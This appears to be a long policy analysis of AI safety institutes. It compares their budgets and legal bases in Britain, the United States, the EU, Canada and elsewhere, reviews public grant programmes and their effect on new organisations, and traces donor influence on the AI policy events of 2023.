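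Public requests don't reveal what companies said in private, and companies have their own reasons to prefer a voluntary testing body to a regulator. Leicht observes that new institutes meet much less resistance than new rules because they place little burden on anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic will also supply Britain's new AI biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, which gives them some influence over a public body. Lobbying may therefore explain why both governments chose institutes that depend on the companies' cooperation, but it doesn't explain why their budgets differ.

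Individual officials explain how Britain's funding began better than they explain what followed. Sunak wanted the taskforce and the summit, and Hogarth recruited quickly. Without them the institute might have opened a year later or concentrated on something else. But the largest sums came after Sunak had left office, and the latest increase was in the first Budget of a new chancellor, John Healey. In the United States, Obernolte, Lofgren and Kratsios all wanted to give CAISI more money. Between them they had influence in both parties, in Congress and in the executive branch, but their support had not raised its budget by December. A British prime minister who agrees with the chancellor can commit the money, whereas each of these Americans controlled only one step of a long process.

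National strategy is a possible explanation for both countries' funding, though perhaps too easy a one. Britain has few companies that build the most capable models, so expertise in testing them is one of the main ways it can influence how others build them. techUK calls the institute one of the country's most credible contributions to AI internationally. The United States is home to most of the leading companies, and its government mainly worries about losing the lead to China, so it could see strict tests as a handicap.

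However, the same strategy could also have justified a large American institute. CAISI's tasks include looking for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI systems and for capabilities that enemies could exploit, which a government preoccupied with China ought to want. Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* argues that monitoring AI capabilities appeals to governments with other priorities because it also serves innovation and national security. This may help explain why Labour kept the British institute and why Trump renamed the American one instead of closing it, but not why the British institute has eight times as much money. That may be partly because Washington prefers to fund existing intelligence and defence agencies. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill from November 2026 that would require developers to submit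 powerful models to the National Security Agency, rather than CAISI, for review before release.

Party conflict clearly affected the American institute, which lost its name and part of its mission after Trump returned to office because it was so closely associated with Biden's order. In Britain both main parties supported the institute, so a change of government did it little harm. Party conflict explains the budgets less well. Congress provided $10 million both when Biden was president and each party controlled one chamber, and when Republicans held the White House and both chambers. It passed the fiscal 2026 spending act by 397 votes to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate, according to fedbudgetguy, in *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*.

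The midterm elections of November 2026 set up another test of whether party control affects funding. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had heavily influenced their choice. House members from both parties have since formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation. If the centre's appropriation stays near $10 million under the new majorities, party control will look even less important. An increase would be harder to interpret, since leading members of both parties already favoured one.

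Legislative control of the budget, which makes American funding hard to raise or cut, fits the evidence best. A new American programme needs money from Congress each year, and Congress often passes a stopgap that generally repeats the previous year's figure. A centre that began with $10 million will therefore tend to stay at that level even if hardly anyone thinks it is the right amount. Congress's independence also protected the centre, because a president who had revoked the founding order and wanted to cut NIST could not cut the centre's budget by himself. A hostile British chancellor with the prime minister's support could probably have done so in one spending review.

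Control of the budget explains why CAISI's funding did not change better than it explains why the funding was so low to begin with. Congress was free to choose a higher figure. It gave NIST as a whole 27 per cent more in fiscal 2026, but evidently too few members wanted an increase for CAISI in that bill.

In the months after the Hugging Face breach, both governments again faced the same events. In Britain the Treasury promised the institute £120 million and created a unit for rogue agents within about 100 days. In the United States Obernolte cited the breach as a reason to give CAISI more money, and about six weeks later Trump signed the stopgap that kept spending largely where it was. Meyer and Minkoff's results suggest that government budgets rise after new laws rather than after bursts of attention. But Britain's rose without a new law, while attention was intense, and in a system where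 a few ministers could act before that attention faded.

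## Why did other governments set up and fund AI safety bodies?

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023. A year later they had formed an international network with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore, according to the UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The other eight members differ so much that a shared national need is unlikely to explain why they all joined so quickly.

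Political scientists use the term "policy diffusion" for the spread of a policy from one state to another. A government may imitate a country it respects without knowing whether the policy works, or it may learn from the other country's results. It may also compete for standing, not wanting others to write the rules without it. Summits add a deadline, since ministers like to have something to announce there. A minister could have all these motives at once, but each should leave different evidence.

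### Imitation, learning, competition and deadlines

The first governments to follow Britain in setting up AI safety institutes had little evidence of results to learn from. Japan opened its institute in February 2024, three months after Britain launched its own. As late as September 2024, the Centre for Future Generations found that the institutes' public work amounted to British model evaluations, draft codes of practice and some broad international coordination.

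Imitation fits the early cases better. Araujo and colleagues think the events leading up to the Bletchley summit heavily influenced the American and Japanese institutes. But if other governments had only been copying the leaders, they would probably have followed them in dropping the word "safety" in 2025. Canada and Singapore still had AI safety institutes by name in July 2026. So did Japan and South Korea that October, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*. (Renaming an institute is also a nuisance, so this is only modest evidence of independence.)

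The Centre for Future Generations attributes the spread of institutes partly to competition, because each country wanted to shape international AI governance according to its own vision. The United States is open about this motive, and in a statement on the network, NIST (2026) promised that the American institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". But a government's aims for an existing institute may not be the reason it created one. Competition should also push budgets up, since a poorly funded institute earns little influence. Some AI companies told the Centre informally that they worked with the British institute because it did the best work, not because it came first. Most of the other known budgets are small, so these governments may have wanted a say in international governance more than they wanted to lead it.

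The evidence that summit deadlines prompted governments to act is stronger. Singapore designated an existing research centre as its AI safety institute in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit. Canada's deputy prime minister had promised money for an institute about six weeks before that summit, but the money was part of the federal budget, so the budget's timetable could explain the date. The European Commission, the EU's executive, originally gave its AI Office the job of carrying out the EU's AI Act, and added the duties of a safety institute when governments announced the network.

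According to Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, Brazil announced an institute at the Paris summit in February 2025, but it was for environmental uses of AI. That hardly fits the definition of an AI safety organisation. Summits evidently encourage governments to announce something, and the quickest thing to announce is a new role for an existing body.

Governments that hosted a summit did not always set up an institute in time for it. South Korea hosted the second summit, but four months later the Centre for Future Generations left it out of a detailed comparison because so little had been announced about South Korea's plans. India hosted the 2026 summit and was not a member of the network that July, although Kore and Dhawan count it among the countries in a second wave of institutes.

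### Dates, money and staff

The table combines official statements with the two comparisons from 2024. The Australian sum comes from the 2026 dataset of events in the field. A dash means the value is missing from this table, though the government may well have published it.

| Body | Announced | Working | Legal basis or parent body | Money | Staff | Nearest summit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | January 2024 | June 2024 | Commission decision; duties under the AI Act | €46.5 million to set up | Over 140, about 40 of them on safety | Bletchley, November 2023 |
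| Canada | April 2024 | Active by July 2026 | Ministerial announcement and federal budget | C$50 million over five years | — | Seoul, May 2024 |
| Japan | — | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | — | — | Bletchley, November 2023 |
| South Korea | — | Active by October 2026 | — | — | — | Seoul, as host |
| Singapore | Designated May 2024 | Research centre since June 2022 | Infocomm Media Development Authority | S$50 million in 2022 | — | Seoul, May 2024 |
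| Australia | — | — | — | A$29.9 million over four years | — | — |
| India | — | — | — | — | — | Hosted the 2026 summit |

Canada's funding averages C$10 million a year and Australia's about A$7.5 million, far below Britain's £66 million and closer to the American institute's $10 million. Singapore's grant came before the first summit, so no summit declaration can have caused it.

The European funding can't be compared with the others' because the AI Office also promotes the use of AI in industry, health and public services, and only one of its six units deals with AI safety.

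### The AI Office: legal duties with borrowed money

The EU's AI Office is the clearest case of an AI safety body with legal duties, but a law did not create it. The European Commission decided to set it up in January 2024, according to TechRepublic's *What is the EU’s AI Office?*, and the decision took effect on 16 June, before the AI Act came into force in August. The Commission's *European AI Office* explains that the act gives the enforcement powers to the Commission, which exercises them through the office. The Commission could therefore reorganise the office at any time, but it would still have to enforce the act.

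The act's origins also predate the letters and summits of 2023. Araujo and colleagues date the EU's plans for an institution to govern AI to 2021. The Bletchley and Seoul summits may have affected what the office does about the most advanced models, but the EU would very probably have created a similar body without them.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, request access to their models and evaluate them. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, according to *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian tportal report that draws on Politico.

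The Commission did not get new funding to match these duties and took the initial €46.5 million from existing budgets. Kroet (2024), in *Commission’s staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals*, reports that the Commission planned to hire about 100 people and move money within the Digital Europe programme, and that member states questioned the plan.

In 2024 TechRepublic expected the European Commission's AI Office to employ more than 140 people, and by 2026 it had roughly that many. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had over 140 staff, including more than 40 in the safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan reports 36 people in the unit, and tportal reports 37.

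AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the office was gaining 38 more people as enforcement began. The existing unit is almost exactly that size, so AP may have counted current staff as new. If the 38 are additional, the unit is roughly doubling.

Even doubling the staff might not be enough. The AI researcher Théophile Touzet estimates that about 35 people supervise the most powerful models and that the job will need more than 150, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. This is one person's estimate, but there is little doubt about the shortage. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, and the head of the whole office had to stand in.

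Dagens PS blames the EU AI Office's slow hiring largely on rigid EU salaries, which compete badly with those at AI companies. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* adds that staff must be EU citizens and that there is pressure to balance 27 nationalities. A larger budget would not remove either restriction.

### Canada: a fixed sum without a legal duty

Canada's AI safety institute is based on a minister's promise, but it has its own allocation in the federal budget for 2024–2029. By July 2026, it had written a piece for the network on how much evaluators should disclose about their tests.

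The EU's AI Office is harder to abolish than Canada's institute, which a future government could close without repealing any duties like those in the EU's AI Act. To end the office's work on advanced models, the EU would have to amend the act, which takes a long negotiation between the Commission, the European Parliament and the member states. Amendments are possible, though. The Commission proposed changes to the act in November 2025, and negotiators agreed on a version in May 2026.

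Canada's AI safety institute has more predictable funding than the EU's AI Office, at least on paper. Its allocation runs until 2029, though nothing guarantees a renewal after that. The AI Act obliges the Commission to supervise developers but doesn't specify how much it must spend, so the Commission can technically comply with an understaffed office. The EU's current seven-year budget ends in 2027, so the office will soon have to compete for money again.

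On balance, the AI Office's funding is more secure, because the EU has to pay somebody to do the work. But only a minimum level of funding is secure, and Touzet estimates that it is about a quarter of what the work needs.

### The Seoul commitment and the network

The network began with a statement of intent that governments released at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Ten countries and the EU joined the agreement. Its stated aim, "to promote the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI", left each of them free to decide what its institute should do. Germany and Italy were among the ten countries but are not separate members today, presumably because the EU represents them. Kenya has since joined the network.

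In Seoul, governments and companies also promised to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including a way to decide when a model would be too dangerous without safeguards. The thresholds were due by the Paris summit in February 2025, but by then the political mood had changed, and Kore and Dhawan write that safety was only a side event there.

The network held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members completed their first joint guidance in July 2026, more than two years after the Seoul summit. The guidance explains how outside evaluators should choose benchmarks, make results comparable, get the best performance from a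 model, and keep records.

This is useful technical work, and a small institute can save money by using methods developed by a larger one. The French institute's contribution in July was about what evaluators should prioritise when resources are limited, and the Japanese and Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop in October 2026, with 30 participants. But this cooperation doesn't oblige any government to spend money, and it may even make a small national budget easier to defend.

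### China

China signed the Bletchley Declaration but does not belong to the international network of AI safety institutes. In October 2024 Araujo and colleagues looked at the Chinese AI Safety Network, a group of existing Chinese organisations that some people describe as China's equivalent of an institute. They found little sign of government involvement and no Chinese-language website. They could not tell whether the network had contributed to the projects on its English website, or whether its members would have done the same work without it.

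Other Chinese bodies, such as the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, may be closer to the state. State money for AI safety could also reach researchers through the general budgets of universities and institutes. China may therefore be spending money on AI safety even without a separate budget line, and a figure for one Chinese body would not be comparable with Canada's or Britain's.

### African governments and the cost of caring

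Most governments that have signed declarations on AI safety have not joined the network. The most detailed evidence on why some governments pay little attention to AI safety is about Africa. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examines 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from ten African governments and the African Union. It also examines strategies from 13 countries and the African Union, and rates how much weight each document gives to economic development and to safety.

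All 14 strategies put great weight on development. Six gave little weight to safety, and only Nigeria's and Morocco's gave it a lot. When governments discussed risks, they mostly focused on disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs. They said very little about longer-term dangers such as the concentration of power or advanced systems pursuing harmful goals. Giving safety a lot of weight therefore doesn't mean that a government is worried about the risks that AI safety institutes were set up to study.

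The obvious explanation for why some governments don't fund AI safety is that a government short of money for clinics and electricity will treat it as a luxury. Iluobe and Selvan accept part of this argument but point out that some of the harms have already happened. For example, altered audio clips and automated accounts helped inflame ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 elections. They also argue that big technology companies influence which issues governments prioritise. Near-term harms have identifiable victims and fit existing kinds of regulation, which makes them easier for politicians to act on.

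The ratings suggest that poverty does not fully explain why some strategies pay little attention to safety. Rwanda and Ethiopia are poorer per person than Egypt and Côte d'Ivoire, but their strategies pay considerably more attention to it. A government's written strategy is also an unreliable guide to what its leaders care about. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium to high on safety, while its public statements scored low.

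The study rates documents, not spending, so it can't show how much any of these governments would pay. It includes no richer countries for comparison, and it covers only Africa's most engaged governments, since most African states have no AI strategy. Of the governments it covers, only Kenya's belongs to the international network, although Nigeria and Morocco gave safety more weight in their strategies. Kore and Dhawan warn that without money and technical staff, institutes in poorer countries may become token members.

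### Do declarations predict budgets?

Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, and the network has ten members. At least 19 signatories are outside it, although the AI Office represents those that are EU countries. Signing a general declaration was a poor guide to whether a government would set up an institute, let alone pay for a large one.

The Seoul agreement was a much better guide. Apart from Germany and Italy, every government that joined it was still in the network two years later. But the agreement may not have caused the institutes, because governments that already had a suitable body, or were planning one, had the most reason to join. Governments that made the same promise also budgeted very different sums, as Britain and the United States did.

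Once an institute exists, it can also influence what its government offers at the next summit. On 9 November 2026 France got governments and seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to back a call for independent evaluations and better incident reporting. The French presidency's statement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The British prime minister offered the expertise of the institute his country had already funded, and the Japanese prime minister cited her country's.

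## Do new agencies and laws lead to new organisations outside government?

A new government AI safety institute is itself a new organisation, but it leads to others outside government only if it makes starting them easier or more worthwhile. It can give a new group a research grant or sign a contract for a service it needs, such as tests of a particular model. It can also consult outsiders regularly, which gives people a reason to set up a body that can send someone to the meetings. A law that requires companies to get independent audits creates customers for organisations that offer them.

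Agencies can also reduce the number of new organisations. They recruit from the small group of experienced people who might otherwise start one, and donors who see officials working on the problem may decide that it no longer needs private money. If these losses were as large as the gains, the founding rate would not change, even though the agency had affected many individual decisions. It therefore helps to look at who received the money and who took the jobs, as well as how many organisations were founded each year.

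### Who received the grants

The British government announced its Systemic Safety Grants at the Seoul summit in May 2024. It committed £4 million at first and planned to raise this to £8.5 million, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. More than 300 applicants competed for 20 grants of up to £200,000. Universities lead 17 of the winning projects listed in UK AISI's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*. The leaders of the other three are the Alan Turing Institute, the health technology company Newton's Tree, and the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety.

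Many of these projects are only loosely related to AI safety. For example, one deals with the privacy risks of smart wearable devices, and part of the programme develops training in AI risks for union workers. The grants brought academics from other fields into AI safety, or at least into work labelled as AI safety, but no new organisation is known to have come from them.

The Alignment Project is closer to what AI safety organisations do. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The 60 winning projects came from eight countries, according to the government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. One winner, LawZero, is a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025, nearly two months before applications opened. Other winners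 already belonged to institutions, such as economists at Yale and MIT who will apply incentive theory to controlling AI systems, and researchers at Stanford who want to make the results of training more predictable. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reported that two of its fellows were among four Canadian winners.

Small sums of government money do not explain the shortage of new organisations. The Alignment Project opened with £15 million (about $20 million). Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared this with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy gave to technical alignment and oversight in 2024. The $12 million excludes Open Philanthropy's other technical safety spending, but it covers the kind of work the British fund was meant to support.

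The grants' terms suit established institutions better than new ones. Applications to the Alignment Project opened on 30 July 2025 and closed on 10 September, according to UK AISI's *How to apply*. A professor can write a proposal in six weeks, but that is hardly enough time to find co-founders and register a charity.

Payment is another obstacle. The institute's Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offers universities and non-profits between £50,000 and £200,000. UK AISI's *Grants* explains that it normally pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient has reported on progress. For a £200,000 project lasting a year, the recipient would have to find nearly £17,000 each month before the government paid it back. A university can cover that from its reserves. A new group usually has none, unless a donor has already provided some. (The institute may make one payment in advance in exceptional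 circumstances.)

Founders can't count on the next round of grants either. In February 2026 the government promised a second round of the Alignment Project for that summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* has since described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to offer more academic grants. The Alignment Project also offered private investment for commercial work, so one of its 60 research projects could still become a company.

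Some private funders favour universities, as governments do. The AI Safety Fund, which leading AI developers set up with philanthropic partners in 2023, has paid researchers at the universities of Illinois and Toronto, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. But private donors also fund people who have no institution yet, as MATS and Apollo show, and public funders have seldom done so.

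The American programme began before the political attention of 2023. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university science, published its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), on 27 February, more than three weeks before the pause letter. The first 11 projects shared $10.9 million, according to ExecutiveGov. They included work on new methods for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Open Philanthropy had given the NSF $5 million to pass on to researchers, so nearly half of this money may have been private.

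NSF said its commitment sent "a clear message to the AI research community". The grants were therefore a signal as well as a structural change, and researchers who already had laboratories were the most likely to notice it.

| Programme | Money | Recipients | New organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | £4 million at first | 20 projects, 17 led by universities | None known |
| Alignment Project | £27 million, partly private | 60 projects | None known |
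| ARIA, theory grants | Part of £59 million | 22 projects, 16 led by universities | Four at most |
| ARIA, new non-profit | £18 million | Nobody | None, because ARIA cancelled it |
| NSF | $10.9 million, partly private | 11 projects | None known |

### The non-profit that ARIA nearly paid for

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder, runs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop tools for proving mathematically that software and control systems are safe. Of the 22 theory grants in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, 16 went to projects led from universities and two to independent researchers. The other four went to the company Hashberg and three small research groups, the Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), Topos Research UK and the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification. Even if all four had been started because of the programme, they would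 account for less than a fifth of the grants. Three of their four projects have already closed, compared with four of the 16 university projects, so a group formed around one of the closed projects would soon have needed other money.

Another part of the programme would have created an organisation directly. In June 2025, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) offered £18 million to a single British non-profit to do machine learning research until the end of 2027. The call invited new founding teams. It excluded companies and universities as hosts because ARIA did not expect them to meet its standards for governance and security. They could, however, set up a separate non-profit with its own board. ARIA also offered to pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months developing their plans.

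This suited founders far better than the other programmes did, but it still depended on private donors. Applicants needed commitments of at least £3.6 million in outside money, conditional on winning. That is roughly three times Apollo's start-up grant from Open Philanthropy.

ARIA stopped the selection before choosing anyone. David Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI had advanced faster than he had expected, and that AI companies would probably soon offer many of the capabilities the non-profit was supposed to develop. He also thought by then that ARIA would more likely than not reject every applicant. When a colleague asked whether they could stop, he agreed, and ARIA's chief executive approved. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* says the £18 million went to the programme's other tools instead.

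In this case AI progress kept a new organisation from being founded. The flexibility of public money allowed ARIA to avoid spending £18 million on research it no longer thought useful, but it also meant that anyone who had spent the summer assembling a team for the competition had to find another backer or give up.

### Contracts and places in consultations

Evaluation groups are the AI safety organisations with the most obvious service to sell to a government. The two best known, METR and Apollo Research, did not start because an agency hired them. METR's team began work in 2022, the year before Britain promised its taskforce. In September 2023 the taskforce named the team as a partner in its first progress report.

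Apollo is a closer case. Its founders announced it a few weeks after the government announced the taskforce's budget, and it became a partner of the taskforce in autumn 2023. But they already had a team and some money when they announced it, so they had probably started before they knew about the taskforce. The prospect of government work may still have helped them persuade donors. The taskforce did not say in its reports what, if anything, it paid either group.

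The market for government contracts may grow. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with assessing AI risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. A contract is more useful to an organisation than a research grant if the customer returns each year. But an official who needs a difficult test done soon will prefer a supplier that has done one before, so the first contracts are more likely to help METR or Apollo grow than to lead to a new competitor.

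Consultations have also mostly involved people who already belonged to organisations. In February 2024 NIST opened a consortium to advise on AI safety, with more than 200 members, including METR. Members could join working groups but were not paid. In September 2024 the EU's AI Office began drafting a code of practice, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. Academics could join both processes through their universities, so the chance to be heard was a weak reason to start a new organisation and a better reason for an existing one to hire a policy specialist.

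### What the laws make companies buy

A legal duty to have AI systems evaluated could give evaluators more reliable income than grants, because customers couldn't stop buying evaluations if they lost interest. The amount would depend on whether the law requires an outside check or merely allows one.

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, which includes attacking them to look for weaknesses. The act lets developers use their own staff. Companies can follow a code of practice to show that they comply, and those that sign its safety chapter promise to bring in qualified independent evaluators. They are exempt if the model is about as safe as one that has already passed such an assessment, or if they search early and can't find anyone suitable.

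The exception for failed searches lets a company go ahead without an evaluator if it can't find one. This weakens the incentive to start an evaluation group, because a shortage of evaluators raises their fees less than it would in an ordinary market.

The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf. This could bring in new suppliers if the Commission pays the experts and does not appoint only university professors.

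New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. They must describe their use of outside assessors but don't have to hire any. A company may hire one anyway, since publicly disclosing that it uses none looks bad.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed letting the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Developers could choose whether to apply, and certification would have given them a defence in some lawsuits over harm. That would have been a strong incentive to buy certification, which could have led new organisations to form to provide it. Another Californian bill, AB 1405, proposed rules on auditors' independence and a state register that auditors would have to join before carrying out certain audits from January 2027. A register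 might help customers trust auditors, but it wouldn't create demand for audits.

At least two organisations have formed around the idea that AI companies will need audits. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute in January 2026. It studies how independent audits of the leading companies should work and argues for them, but does not sell them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, launched in 2025, offers insurance for AI agents along with a safety standard and audits. Brundage's institute is trying to create demand for audits, while the insurance company could do well without these laws because its customers want to reassure their own buyers. Neither is good evidence that an existing legal duty led to a new organisation.

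The market for auditing the most powerful models may also stay small, since perhaps a dozen companies build them. If each company needed two or three outside evaluations a year, a handful of specialist groups could do all the work, and large accounting and certification firms might compete for it. A strict audit law could therefore greatly increase existing evaluators' revenue without leading to many new evaluators.

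### The people whom agencies hired

Agencies have recruited people who could have started organisations, including some who already had. Paul Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center before he joined the American institute. Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director of Safeguarded AI, had founded Principles of Intelligence, which brings AI researchers together with neuroscientists and physicists, according to ARIA. The British taskforce hired the academics David Krueger and Yarin Gal as research leads, and also hired Jade Leung from OpenAI, according to the Centre for Future Generations.

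By 2026 the British institute had recruited over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some of these recruits might otherwise have founded organisations. If 10 per cent had done so, which is the rate MATS reports for its alumni, and they had worked in pairs, there would have been about five more organisations, compared with the 60 in McAleese's tables since 2022. This rough estimate could be too low, because the institute's senior staff have more experience than most MATS alumni, or too high, because many of them would presumably have stayed at the AI companies.

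Government hiring may only delay the founding of some organisations. Geoffrey Irving, who now leads Resolution, was the British institute's chief scientist when the Alignment Project opened. Coefficient Giving's $160 million for Resolution is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project's fund. Irving was a well-known researcher before he joined the government, so the institute alone did not make him a founder. But running a large research programme and dealing with ministers and AI companies are useful preparation for starting an organisation of Resolution's size.

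Government involvement has not led the largest donor to withdraw, and some donors have put money into public programmes such as the Alignment Project. These gifts may leave less money for new organisations outside government. Open Philanthropy gave $5 million to the NSF, a public body, which selected the recipients by its usual methods. The same sum would have covered three start-up grants like Apollo's.

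### New subjects for existing researchers

Public grants can explain only some of the growth because of their timing. The British institute chose its first grantees after it changed its name in February 2025, and awarded the Alignment Project's money a year later. Those grants can't have paid for the surge in technical groups in 2021 and 2022 or for the record number of foundings in 2024. Only the NSF's programme and ARIA's theory grants could have paid anyone by then, and both mainly supported universities.

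The type of grant probably matters more than the amount. The Canadian department in Ramos's study gave some of its money to organisations themselves, whereas the British and American programmes pay for research projects. A project grant covers a researcher's time on an agreed question but seldom the months founders spend looking for partners, renting an office and deciding what to work on, which private donors have usually funded.

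Public money has been much better at changing what existing researchers do than at creating new organisations. The Alignment Project got economists and physicists to work on alignment, as ARIA did with specialists in some very abstract branches of mathematics. This increases the number of people and papers in AI safety but not the number of organisations, which fits the pattern in the conference papers.

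Researchers who rely on public money have to change subject when the funder does. HASH, a start-up in ARIA's programme, interviewed more than 80 people about how AI could improve the supply of medicines. ARIA then dropped the planned second round for such applications and moved the money towards cybersecurity, though it let existing projects finish and considered extending a few. It now wants teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, working in eight-week cycles while a separate team tries to break the results. Existing security firms and university groups can meet those terms, but a new group that wants to study whether a model might deceive its operators would still need a private donor to get started.

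## Can the causes be separated if the movement helped to make its own openings?

Existing AI safety organisations write open letters, brief legislators and lend staff to governments, so the movement may have partly created the political attention that seems to produce new organisations. But a group founded in 2024 can't have created the political openings of 2023, so only older organisations and their donors could have done so.

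The donors also make the causes harder to separate. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, they spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about ten years persuading elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. This created a supply of people for AI companies, think tanks and government. A foundation that expects powerful AI soon may pay for a group that writes open letters, for advisers in Congress and for start-up grants, all in the same few years. Attention and the number of new organisations would then rise together even if neither affected the other.

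### Who was behind the events of 2023

AI safety organisations produced the two famous letters of 2023 themselves. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reports that Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million in late 2022, months before the center published the extinction statement. There is no sign that the foundation commissioned the statement.

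The organisations had less control over what Congress did. On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the think tank RAND, emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He claimed to have shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. Less than four weeks later, Sam Altman asked senators at a hearing for a licensing system, though he may not have got the idea from RAND. So a proposal was ready when the hearing drew attention to the issue, as the policy window theory predicts.

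That same month, RAND received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy to study risks from advanced AI. A spokesperson denied that the money influenced RAND's recommendations.

RAND may also have influenced President Biden's executive order. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that RAND's head, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed an executive action expected the following week. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* claims that RAND heavily shaped the order. But the Daily Beast article is hostile commentary, and Matheny had reason to claim credit in front of his staff.

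| Event | Organiser | Contribution from AI safety organisations or their donors | Likely without them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | Future of Life Institute | Wrote it | No |
| Extinction statement | Center for AI Safety | Wrote it and gathered signatures | No |
| Senate hearing | Senators | A licensing plan was already circulating among staffers | Yes |
| Senate forums | Chuck Schumer and three other senators | Donor-funded fellows in the three senators' offices | Probably |
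| Executive order | White House | Analysis from RAND, by its head's account | Probably, with different contents |
| Bletchley summit | British government | Helped prepare it | Probably, with a different agenda |

The last column is a judgement based mainly on the fact that ChatGPT had made AI a subject politicians could hardly ignore.

It is even harder to judge how much the organisations influenced the results. *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (Frazier, 2024) takes the section on risks in the Senate's 2024 roadmap as evidence of the AI safety community's influence, but any roadmap for AI legislation would very probably have discussed risks.

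### Fellows in Washington

The best-documented route from donors into government is a fellowship that Open Philanthropy planned before ChatGPT existed. In its call for applicants, *Technology Policy Fellowship*, Open Philanthropy expected the first placements to begin in early or mid-2022. The fellowship offered full funding for people to work on AI or biotechnology in Congress, the executive branch or think tanks. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows.

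The people running the programme worked as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they could set up their own organisation, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. By October 2023 Horizon fellows worked for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators helping Schumer with AI legislation, though Young's office said its fellow dealt mainly with biotechnology. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed AI licensing, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

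The programme has grown since then. Horizon Institute for Public Service's 2026 job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate*, reports more than 80 placements since 2022 and 35 more planned for 2026. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a donor adviser's case for funding it, says everyone who completed the fellowship has stayed in policy or public service.

It has also become harder to see who pays. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, lists 2024 gifts of $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both pass on other people's gifts, and the filings don't name the original donors.

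A private fellowship can lead to a lasting change in government. TechCongress, a non-profit that places technologists in Congress, launched a digital service fellowship in 2020 to help Congress work online. TechCongress says the House of Representatives then created and paid for a permanent digital service. The Horizon fellows have not yet achieved anything comparable in AI safety. They worked for senators at the centre of the debate, but Congress still gave the American AI safety institute only $10 million a year. If donors could secure public funding by placing staff, the effect should have been largest in Washington, where they spent much of their policy money.

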